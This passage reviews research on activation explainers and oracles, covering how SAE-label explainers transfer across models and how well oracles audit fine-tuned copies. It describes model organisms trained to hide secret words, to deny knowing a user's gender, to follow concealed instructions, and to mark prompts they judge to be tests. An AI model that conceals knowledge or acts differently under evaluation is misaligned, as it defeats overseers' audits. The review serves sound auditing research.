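A shared space could also let researchers reuse labels without reusing an explainer. Kim and colleagues trained one SAE on the shared space and compared its 32 most active latents when different models processed the same text. On average, two models had about 24 of the 32 in common. If the latents keep their meanings across models, one set of labels could work for every model connected to the space. However, this SAE reconstructed each model's activations less accurately than an SAE trained on that model alone.

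### The cost of each route

| Route | Labels for the new subject | Trained parameters | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native explainer, Meng and colleagues | 12,000 to 48,000 latents | The layers above the injection point | About 1 GPU-hour for 1B or 4B, 8 for 27B |
| Linear adapter, Meng and colleagues | 200 latents, to choose a version | About 6 or 14 million | Two GPUs, no time given |
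| Full training, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | None specific to the subject | 373 million | 14.3 GPU-hours for one epoch of each stage |
| Adapter only, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | None specific to the subject | 241 million | Not given |
| Shared space, Kim and colleagues | None | 13 to 25 million | 3,000 training steps |

For small models, the main benefit of an adapter is that it avoids the need for new labels, since training a native explainer for Gemma 3 1B or 4B takes only about an hour on one GPU. Fitting the adapter requires running both the small model and the 27B model over tens of millions of tokens, and the 27B explainer then uses more compute for every description. Retraining therefore makes more sense when good labels already exist, while an adapter is more useful for a new model that nobody has labeled.

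*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reduces training compute mostly by using a smaller explainer. Training a 12B model to explain its own activations took 33.6 GPU-hours for one epoch of each stage, compared with 14.3 for a 4B explainer. The smaller explainer's validation loss was slightly worse, at 1.659 instead of 1.600. The researchers also stored the subject's activations in advance, so they didn't have to keep the subject in memory during training.

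Covering many layers could cancel out these savings, since each adapter handles one layer of one subject model. Adapters for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 7.7 billion parameters in total, nearly as many as the model itself. Linear adapters are much smaller, but each one would still need fitting and testing.

Freezing the explainer also keeps it from forgetting what it has learned. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows how much an explainer can forget when it learns a new task. The researchers trained an explainer on classification and gist questions, then fine-tuned it on factual ones. Its BERTScore rose from 0.143 to 0.366 on factual questions but fell from 0.314 to 0.195 on the original tasks. Training on all the tasks together avoided this, scoring 0.361 on factual questions and 0.314 on the original tasks, but required keeping the old training data.

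Fine-tuning an explainer on a new subject could similarly make it worse at describing the old one, though the paper doesn't test this. Training only a new adapter leaves the explainer and the old adapter unchanged, so the descriptions of the old subject stay the same.

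## Using an explainer on fine-tuned versions of its subject

Developers often fine-tune one base model into many versions, and an auditor may have an explainer for the base model but none for the version under investigation. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to give financial advice, and the auditor suspects the model now recommends reckless investments. The auditor can either give the fine-tuned model's activations to the existing explainer or train a new explainer on the fine-tuned model.

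An explainer is easier to reuse directly on a fine-tuned version of its subject than on an unrelated model, because the fine-tuned version has the same layers, width and tokenizer, and its directions have usually moved only a little. The near tie between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 as backbones suggests that an explainer can tolerate small differences of this kind. But an auditor wants to know what fine-tuning changed, and the explainer wasn't trained on those changes.

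Reading activations also has a clear advantage over reading text when the subject is a fine-tuned copy. An oracle can often answer by reconstructing the input text, but Bauer and colleagues point out that even if a model given only the text did just as well, explainers that read activations would still be useful for auditing different models. The base model can't work out from the text what a copy learned in fine-tuning, because that knowledge is in the copy's weights.

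### How to train an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues make their oracle by training a LoRA on all of the subject's linear layers, so only one model needs to be in memory. The subject produces the activations with the LoRA switched off, then answers questions about them as the oracle with the LoRA switched on.

The million training examples come from three sources:

- **Context prediction (600,000 examples).** The oracle receives one or more consecutive activations and predicts the tokens just before or after them. The texts are web pages and chats, and they need no labels.
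- **Classification (336,000).** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions based on seven existing datasets, for example about a review's sentiment or a sentence's tense.
- **System prompts (64,000).** The activations come from conversations in which hidden instructions told the model to act in some way, such as like a pirate. The oracle answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

As in the layer tests described earlier, the activations come from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the subject model's depth, and the prompt specifies the layer. A newer recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses every layer.

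Training an explainer took about 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports about 36 hours on one B200 for Qwen3.6-27B. This is a modest amount of compute for one model, but an auditor with dozens of fine-tuned copies to check would need much more to train an explainer for each.

### Reading what fine-tuning added

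Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on the original models, then used the oracles unchanged on copies of those models that had been fine-tuned to hide something.

One test used 20 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT that play the word game Taboo. Each copy gives clues about a secret word but never says it. The researchers demanded the word, collected the copy's activations, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other copies had learned to assume that the user was male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender, and the oracle named the right gender 97% of the time. On copies of Llama-3.3-70B that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier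 method. The encoded instruction was in the prompt, so this result is weaker evidence that the oracle can recover knowledge stored in a copy's weights.

These are good results for an oracle that had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but they don't show that an auditor needs an oracle. On one of the three tests, the oracle did worse than a method that uses no activations and simply has the fine-tuned model continue a text that begins with words like "The secret is".

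A harder test used 100 invented people. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the models on biographies that gave each person favorites such as a food, a sport and a drink, shuffled so that a name gave no hint of them. They then ran a copy on a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle to name her favorite food from the copy's activations. Accuracy was only about 14% on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained model reading its own activations, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The copies may not store these facts in an easily readable form. They answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time, but got only about 55% of yes-or-no questions right.

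Oracles can also describe differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. An auditing agent used these descriptions on six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky finance or dangerous sports. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means it found the topic but not that the advice was harmful. An existing method scored the same but needed tuning for each model.

More varied training generally helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures on 12 combinations of model and test, and the full mixture was best on 10. To separate variety from quantity, they trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each. One trained only on questions about classification and system prompts, while 60% of the other's examples were context prediction. The second oracle did better on most tests, although it had trained on far fewer questions and answers. Training on all million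 examples helped further. The size of the benefit varied, though. On the Gemma and Llama copies with secrets, training on system prompts alone already matched the earlier interpretability methods, but on Qwen it did poorly.

The oracle's accuracy on secret words was only 21%. The obvious way to improve it is to train the oracle on the fine-tuned copy it will read, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't try this.

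### Oracles trained on the fine-tuned copy

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made that comparison with Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned copies to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. *Cooperative* copies give clues, and *strict* copies also learn to refuse attempts to extract the word. They trained one version of each kind only on Taboo data and another on an equal mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

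They then trained oracles with Karvonen and colleagues' data. Every oracle was a LoRA on the original Qwen3-8B, and they differed only in which model supplied the training activations. Using the original model matters because an oracle built from a Taboo copy might have inherited its tendency to keep secrets.

The table shows how often each oracle named the secret word, averaged over the five words.

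| Copy being read | What the copy was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a copy with another word | Oracle trained on a copy with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Told to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
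| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Cooperative, half chat | Giving a hint | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Cooperative, half chat | Giving a fixed neutral reply | 84% | 33% | 15% |
| Strict, Taboo data only | Giving a hint | 44% | 39% | 37% |

The top row holds the paper's headline figures. A caption in the paper describes them as averages over all the situations, but the detailed results show they come from hints alone.

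Training on the copy made the oracle worse at finding that copy's secret. Some wrong answers were close, such as "tree" when the secret was "leaf". When Bersia and Gaintseva also counted near-synonyms and good clues as correct, the three figures for hints rose to 99%, 86% and 51%, but the gap remained.

The rows with a fixed reply are the most revealing. The oracle may be able to guess the word from the meaning of a hint, but not from a reply such as "Okay, got it". With fixed replies, the original model's oracle still found the word 68% of the time, but oracles trained on copies with a different word almost never did. Retraining therefore caused a general loss of the ability to find hidden words and a further loss specific to the word in the training copy.

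A copy with two secrets, leaf and moon, gave a cleaner test of the specific loss because both words were in the same activations. While the copy gave hints, the original model's oracle assigned an average probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf copy assigned 0.011 and 0.239, and the one trained on the moon copy assigned 0.069 and 0.143. Each of these two oracles lost proportionally much more probability on its own copy's word than on the other.

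The differences are small for strict copies, partly because even the original model's oracle almost never found the word when a strict copy refused a direct demand.

### Where the word gets lost

A retrained oracle might fail to detect the secret word in the activations, or detect it but not report it. To find out which, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to identify the word from the oracle's internal states. When copies were giving hints, classifiers using states near the end of the network were right about 93% of the time for retrained oracles and 94% for the original model's oracle (guessing would give 20%). But when the researchers applied a retrained oracle's output layer to the same states, the word ranked far down the list of tokens. For the leaf copies, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the original model's oracle and 8,788 in the leaf oracle, out of about 152,000 tokens.

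They conclude that the oracle still represents the word but fails to output it. The classifiers alone are not strong evidence for this. Their inputs were averaged over the oracle's answer, so if the leaf oracle reliably answered "tree", a classifier could learn that "tree" means the leaf copy. Each word also came from only two copies, so a classifier might recognize the copy instead of the word.

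Bersia and Gaintseva ran a more convincing experiment, switching off the LoRA in six of the oracle's layers at a time and measuring the probability of the secret word. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 multiplied the probability by 1.5 to 3 for all five words. The probability returned nearly to the level of the original model's oracle for "flag" and "moon", and to roughly half that level for the others. Switching off the LoRA in the last six layers barely raised the probability, and switching it off in the first six reduced it to almost zero. So the retrained oracle can still get the word from the activations, but what it learned in its middle layers prevents it from outputting the word.

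The oracle's confidence doesn't show when its answers are wrong. For hints from leaf copies, the leaf oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. Asking the oracle how sure it is wouldn't help much either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that self-reported confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The training data suggest a cause. Suppose fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector $d$, which represents the secret word, to every activation. With $h(x)$ for the original model's activation on text $x$, the oracle then trains on the loss

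$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log p\big(y \mid q,\ h(x) + d\big),$$

where $q$ is a question about the text and $y$ is its answer. The answer depends on $x$ and never on $d$, so mentioning the secret word can only increase the loss. The oracle learns to treat $d$ as background. An oracle trained on the original model has never encountered $d$ as a constant, so it reads it as content.

On this account, blind spots should be largest in copies that carry the secret word even on unrelated texts. To measure whether copies do this, Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the change in activations on prompts such as arithmetic questions and converted the result into a ranking of tokens. In cooperative copies trained only on Taboo data, the secret word ranked between about 350 and 3,800 for four of the five words, compared with about 75,000 for a random match. Mixing in chat data made those traces much fainter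 and shrank the blind spot. The fifth word, "book", ranked about 47,000 even without chat data, yet the book oracle's score on hints still fell from 94% to 45%. Either the ranking misses some traces, or a constant vector is only part of the explanation.

The study covers five short, concrete nouns and one model. It also injected activations at the oracle's layer 18, whereas Karvonen and colleagues injected them after the second layer. Nobody has yet shown that an oracle develops a similar blind spot for a hidden goal or a false belief.

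### The subject's own training matters too

The models in these tests learned their hidden behaviors through brief, narrow training. A model outside these tests might learn an unwanted behavior as a small part of a much longer training process, which could make the behavior harder to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with two 1-billion-parameter models and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They taught each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that every version showed the quirk about equally often. An oracle then described the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and those of a reference model on unrelated prompts. Another language model, which had not been told the quirk, had to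 identify it from these descriptions.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Average of the versions trained directly | 41.1% |
| Quirk mixed into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learned by imitating the answers of a model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The middle row is the closest to how a quirk might arise in practice. To instill the quirk in this version, the researchers changed or added less than 2.5% of the data in one stage of the model's original training. For the bottom row, they trained a clean model of a different architecture on a quirky model's answers. They suggest that direct training leaves an easily detected trace because its data are unnatural in style, and that a model trained on another model's ordinary answers doesn't acquire that trace.

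Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and clearly easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Mixing in chat data is therefore not a reliable way to make such tests realistic, although Karvonen and colleagues used it for that purpose.

These models are small and their quirks are simple, but the gap between 41.1% and 10.8% is a good reason to expect less success on real models than on models built for testing. A reference model also helped, and an auditor may not have one.

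Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested an oracle on a more heavily modified copy. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents, followed by two further stages, until it added the symbol § to its answer when it classified a prompt as a test. They then used an oracle built on the original model to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. With the best of 18 ways of asking, the oracle's median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.632, where guessing gives 0.5. The same model without the oracle's LoRA reached 0.580 with its own best way of asking, so oracle training added little.

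Simple classifiers fit on the original model did only slightly better than the oracle, with a median of 0.661, so the information may be hard to find for any method that has not seen the copy. The oracle's poor result may also be due to the distance between the copy and the original. Training an oracle on the copy would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Donnelly and colleagues didn't do this.

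### When to retrain

For a narrowly fine-tuned copy, the original model's oracle is the better choice. In the only direct comparison, retraining the oracle on the copy didn't clearly help for any kind of subject, and it made the results much worse when the copy's secret was present everywhere. An auditor can't easily check whether a retrained oracle misses the secret, because the check requires knowing it. If an auditor does retrain, it makes sense to keep the old oracle, ask both the same questions, and closely examine anything only the old one reports.

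The questions the oracle learns to answer probably matter more than whether it trains on fine-tuned copies. The natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, described earlier, became much better at naming the secrets of unseen copies after it was rewarded for naming other copies' secrets. It would have lost that reward by ignoring a secret, whereas Bersia and Gaintseva's setup had no penalty for doing so.

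Retraining the oracle should become more worthwhile as a fine-tuned model moves further from the original, because the old oracle will misread more of its activations. No published experiment shows how far the model has to move before retraining is worthwhile. Researchers could find out by giving a model extended ordinary fine-tuning, saving checkpoints along the way, and training the same secret into a copy of each. On each copy, they would compare the original model's oracle with one retrained on the same checkpoint without the secret. The retrained oracle could adapt to the model's new activation directions without learning to ignore the secret.

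## What successes and failures of transfer show about what explainers learn

The retrained oracles in Bersia and Gaintseva's study could still get the secret word from a copy's activations, but they had learned not to output it. So an explainer's answers depend on more than how well it reads vectors. Training could give an explainer any of four things, and each would lead to different results when the target changes.

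| What training gives the explainer | New layer or unit type | New subject model |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table of directions and their labels | Works only where directions nearly repeat | Fails unless a map sends vectors close to stored ones |
| The format and habits of the labels | Answers look right but depend little on the vector | The same |
| A way to express meanings the backbone already represents | Works for vectors that resemble the backbone's own activations | Works once a good map exists, with few or no new labels |
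| A reporting policy, which decides what to mention | The explainer may detect something and leave it out | The same |

An explainer can learn all four at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes to a result.

### Combined and reversed directions

Looking up training labels explains part of most explainers' success, since copying the label of the nearest training latent already scores fairly well. But lookup can't easily explain the combined descriptions Meng and colleagues got by injecting two decoder directions together. For example, injecting the directions for river names and overflowing produced "river overflow".

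Some of these combinations could come from the format of the labels. Neuronpedia's labels sometimes join two terms with "and", as in "energetic social activities and atmospheres", so an explainer that detects two concepts may join them the same way. That would account for "deadlines and exhaustion" but not for "river overflow" or "love of coffee", which relate the two concepts in a sensible way.

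Meng and colleagues also reversed single directions by injecting $-v$ instead of $v$. They looked at pairs of latents with similar descriptions but very different directions.

| Descriptions of the two latents | Descriptions after reversal | Cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| "lessons learned" and "lessons" | "lesson plan" for both | 0.090 |
| "recent events and time" and "recent events" | "dates and years" for both | 0.178 |
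| "accessing information or services" and "more information" | "to do" and "how to do something" | 0.002 |

The meaning shifted similarly within each pair. A lookup table could produce this only if it had entries with similar labels near two reversed directions that have little in common. It seems more likely that the explainer's upper layers process the two directions in related ways.

Like the combined descriptions, these are selected cases. Reversal is also hard to score, because an SAE latent never has a negative activation and so has no reference label for $-v$. But researchers could define the activation of $-v$ on any token as the inner product of $-v$ with the residual stream, as Li and colleagues do for other directions. They could then compute a simulation score for each reversed description.

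On held-out latents, labels from Li and colleagues' explainer had a slightly higher simulation score (45.1) than Neuronpedia's own labels (43.3), which is further evidence against pure lookup. If the errors in Neuronpedia's labels are unrelated to one another, the explainer can't learn them as a pattern, and it may learn the more regular link between directions and correct labels. But the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so the explainer's typical wording may raise its score.

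### What an explainer can learn without the vector

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* separates the explainer's label habits from its reading of activations by removing parts of the explainer. The full system has an adapter, which turns the subject's activation into soft tokens, and a LoRA on the backbone, which is trained on questions and answers.

| Version | Soft tokens | LoRA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
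| Backbone alone | None | No | Poor, especially on facts |
| Random adapter | From an untrained adapter | No | No better than the backbone alone |
| Text inversion only | From an adapter trained to reproduce the text | No | Modest improvement |
| LoRA only | None | Yes | Much better on classification, weak on facts and gist |
| Full system | From the trained adapter | Yes | Best on facts and gist |

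The version with only a LoRA received no information about the text, yet it improved substantially on classification questions. It could do this by learning what answers usually look like. For example, the reference answer to one question about tone begins "The tone is confrontational and dismissive, as seen in terms like". If an explainer always answers in this form, its answer will share many words with the reference regardless of the text. But a question such as "What country is this place located in?" has a short answer that depends on the text, so the explainer needs the adapter's signal.

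On new subject models, cross-decoding fell behind self-decoding most consistently on factual questions. These questions are a better test of transfer than classification, where part of the apparent transfer may come from a LoRA that has learned the answer format, which doesn't change with the subject model.

An ablation by Li and colleagues gives a more precise estimate for a different task, predicting how a swapped activation affects a model's answer. They trained one explainer with the original text and the new activation in the prompt, trained another without the activation, and scored both by exact match.

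| Explainer | Qwen3-8B as subject | Llama-3.1-8B as subject |
|---|---|---|
| The subject itself, with the activation | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| The subject itself, trained without the activation | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, with the activation | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| The subject itself, untrained | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Removing the activation lowered the score by only about four points, so an explainer that never received the vector still got about 93% of the improvement from training. The prompt listed the possible answers, which made the new one easier to guess. This result shows that an explainer can score well on a task about activations while hardly using them. It doesn't apply to descriptions of SAE latents, where the vector is the only information about the latent.

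### Knowledge from the text and from the explainer

When an explainer answers questions about a raw activation, it might reconstruct the input text and answer from that, or it might use its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They use "privileged information" to mean information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

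The first tests used six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. One explainer was a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model fine-tuned with LatentQA, an earlier method for training models to answer questions about activations. It read activations from the original model and averaged 64% correct. The original model, given the input text instead of activations, also averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B as both subject and explainer, the text-only model averaged 68% and the explainer 61%.

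They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations and gave its reconstructions to the ordinary Llama model. Llama averaged 64% this way, compared with 61% for the explainer reading the same layer. The explainer may not work this way internally, but these questions can't show that it does more than recover the input and answer from it.

A harder test used invented people, whose attributes a model can know only from training. The researchers fine-tuned three subject models, each on a different set of biographies. In the first set, attributes such as country and favorite food fit the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows accuracy on each person's country.

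| Biographies the subject learned | Explainer reading activations | Untrained model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

The 72% overstates the explainer's success, because the explainer was mostly guessing from names. When it read activations from the subject model trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that model had learned.

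Finally, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave the explainer knowledge of its own by fine-tuning it on a larger set of made-up biographies before its LatentQA training. The explainer averaged 24% across the six attributes when the subject had also learned these biographies and 27% when it had not, so there is no sign that the subject's knowledge contributed anything. Each attribute had at most 10 possible values, so an explainer that had memorized the values could reach 10% or more by guessing.

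This is strong criticism of the datasets and explainers tested, but it doesn't show that explainers can never report what a subject has learned. The original model's oracle often found a Taboo copy's secret word even when the copy gave only a fixed neutral reply. The results may differ because a Taboo copy can carry its secret in many of its activations, while a person's favorite food may not appear in an activation until a question requires it.

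The risk of guessing is greater when a large explainer reads a small subject. A 27B explainer will have learned many facts that a 1B subject hasn't, and a plausible mapped vector may be enough to make it output them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest checking for this with inputs on which the subject and the explainer would give different answers. If the explainer's answer changes to match the subject's when it receives the activation, it is probably reading the subject.

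### Meanings the backbone already represents

The speed of learning is some of the best evidence that training teaches an explainer to express meanings it already represents. Meng and colleagues' explainer made most of its progress with its first 1,500 labels. That is too few to teach a model what thousands of concepts mean, but could be enough to teach it to name the concept behind an injected direction.

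This account also fits the large gap between the Llama and Qwen explainers on full activations, which neither had trained on.

Transfer failed even more clearly when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral explainer directly on Llama's activations, with no map between the models. On the six sets of factual questions, it averaged about 8%, compared with 61% for the Llama explainer at the same layer. The two models have the same width, so Ministral could accept the vectors, but it apparently couldn't interpret them on new questions. Yet *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports good transfer from Llama to Qwen with an adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of texts. The contrast suggests that the backbone needs the subject's vectors in a form close to its own, and that ordinary explainer training doesn't put them in that form.

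The results on invented people show that an explainer can fail even when its backbone has the right concepts. The shuffled attributes were ordinary foods and countries, and the explainer still failed. Its complete failure on made-up attributes makes sense if the backbone has no representation of them. It also makes sense that oracles can name secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", because the backbone represents those words even though it has no information about which one is the secret. Besides the backbone having the concepts, the activation must contain the fact, and the explainer must rely on the activation more than on its own guess.

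### What explainers leave out

An explainer's reporting policy is easiest to see when two explainers receive the same vectors but describe different things. This happened with the small maps trained on latents and on topics, because their training labels rewarded different answers.

Training also affects how specific an explainer's descriptions are. When Bauer and colleagues replaced an oracle's conversational training questions with harder ones about a model's reasoning, its measured hallucination at first got worse. They attribute this to the oracle's more specific claims, which gave it more chances to be wrong. A vague description such as "the model is solving a math problem" will rarely be wrong, but it isn't very useful. If an explainer becomes vaguer on a new subject model, its hallucination rate can stay the same while its descriptions become less useful.

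A free-text answer can therefore hide what an explainer has detected. When an auditor can list the possible answers, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* recommends measuring the probability the oracle gives to each one. Otherwise, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. Scoring listed answers can reveal information that the oracle wouldn't normally mention, but measuring agreement can't, because a biased oracle may give the same wrong answer 20 times.

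Researchers can distinguish two kinds of failed transfer by comparing the probability the explainer assigns to the right answer with the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. If the right answer is much more probable but rarely appears in free text, the explainer has probably extracted the information from the vector and needs different training questions. If the right answer isn't much more probable, researchers can train a classifier on the subject's activations to check whether they contain the information.

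### How much failure is measurement error

Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that their judge had scored zero and classified about 45% as explainer failures. This includes about 27% that they counted as genuine explainer errors and another 18% where the latent fires on fewer than one token in 100,000. The rest came from faulty reference labels (43.5%) and judge errors (11%), so more than half of the zeros were not explainer failures.

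Differences in label quality between targets can look like a failure to transfer. When Li and colleagues moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-2-9B and retrained their explainer, its judge score fell by 33 points. But the score for nearest-neighbor lookup, which uses no trained explainer, also fell, by 26 points. Much of the drop therefore probably came from the labels or the latents.

The quality of SAE latents can also differ between layers of one model. Meng and colleagues applied the same filter to SAEs with 262,000 latents at several layers of Gemma 3 27B. After they set aside the test sets, at least 48,000 labeled latents were left for training at layer 16, but fewer than 24,000 at layer 31. An explainer trained on layer 16 would probably score lower on random latents from layer 31, even if it read the new directions perfectly.

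Filtering the labels helps, but Meng and colleagues used the same Qwen3-30B model to filter them and to judge the explainer's descriptions. The test latents are therefore those whose labels the model rated as clear and convincing, and it may also rate similar descriptions more highly.

Simulation scores don't require reference labels, but a simulator trained on one kind of unit or subject model may do badly on another, even with a perfect description. A simple check is to have people write careful descriptions of a few dozen new units and score those descriptions with the same simulator. If they also score low, the problem is probably the simulator or the units rather than the explainer.

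### Vague descriptions that fit many latents

Other measurement faults make transfer look better than it is. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) studied 722 hand-labeled SAE latents from two models. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. An explainer that always wrote "plural nouns" would therefore match the human label for 14% of these latents without reading any vector.

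On average, a label provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify one latent among 722. The missing 2.85 bits leave about as much uncertainty as a choice among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ latents. Labels probably overlap more in this collection than they would in a random sample of latents, because most of its common labels concern singular and plural words. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much as these but didn't test any.

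The usual scores miss this fault because they test each description against its own latent and not against similar ones. McCann proposes a *discrimination score*, which asks whether a description $E$ can distinguish latent $f$ from its $k$ most similar neighbors:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t_f, E) > J(t_g, E)\big].$$

Here $t_f$ is a text that activates $f$ but not its neighbor $g$, and $t_g$ is a text that activates $g$ but not $f$. $J(t, E)$ is a judge model's estimate of how likely a latent with description $E$ is to fire on text $t$. If "plural nouns" fits both latents equally well, the judge can't distinguish the two texts, and the score is about 0.5. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as ordinary scoring. It would be especially useful for evaluating transfer, because an explainer that can detect only the general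 meaning of an unfamiliar vector may still write descriptions broad enough for a lenient judge to accept.

A similar problem affects tests with secret words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often their explainers named a word when describing model copies that hid a different word. Most words rarely appeared by mistake, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies with other secrets. A high success rate on "book" is therefore much weaker evidence that the explainer detected the secret than the same rate on a word it rarely names by mistake.

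### Controls for a transfer test

Each of these problems has a fairly simple control. The table lists comparisons to make with the transferred explainer, all on the same test units.

| Comparison | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| An explainer trained on the new target | The new target is harder for any explainer |
| Nearest-neighbor lookup in the original training data | The test units are near-copies of training units |
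| The same explainer, given another unit's vector | Vague descriptions or common words match by chance |
| A model given the input text but no activation | The answer was available from the text |
| The explainer, given the question but no vector | The answer came from its own knowledge or habits |
| Careful human descriptions, scored in the same way | The labels, judge or simulator are at fault |

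For the test with another unit's vector, let $s_{ij}$ be the score when the explainer reads unit $i$ and the judge compares its description with the reference for unit $j$. The part of the score that depends on the correct vector is

$$D = \text{mean}(s_{ii}) - \text{mean}(s_{ij}), \quad i \neq j.$$

If an explainer names "book" for 60% of the copies that hide it and 40% of the others, $D$ is only 20 percentage points. The baseline, here 40%, matters most when scores are low. For example, reference agreement was 3.9% for one late layer of Gemma 3 1B, and without a baseline we can't tell how much of that came from reading the vectors.

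Comparing explainers fairly also requires matching their training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* retrained every competing explainer on the same data and chose each one's best layer on a separate validation set. Without these controls, a difference between two explainers could come from their training questions or from a poorly chosen layer.

For long descriptions, a single score can fail to distinguish omissions from invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) measures the two separately, testing what can be predicted from the explanation without the source text and whether the source text supports each claim. A vague explainer would do badly on the first test but could do well on the second, while one that invents details would fail the second.

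Published transfer tests use some of these controls, but apparently none uses all of them. Meng and colleagues made the most important comparison, between their adapters and native explainers on the same latents, but they didn't report a lookup score or a test with the wrong vectors. The test with the wrong vectors would be the easiest to add, because it only requires running the judge again on existing descriptions and references.
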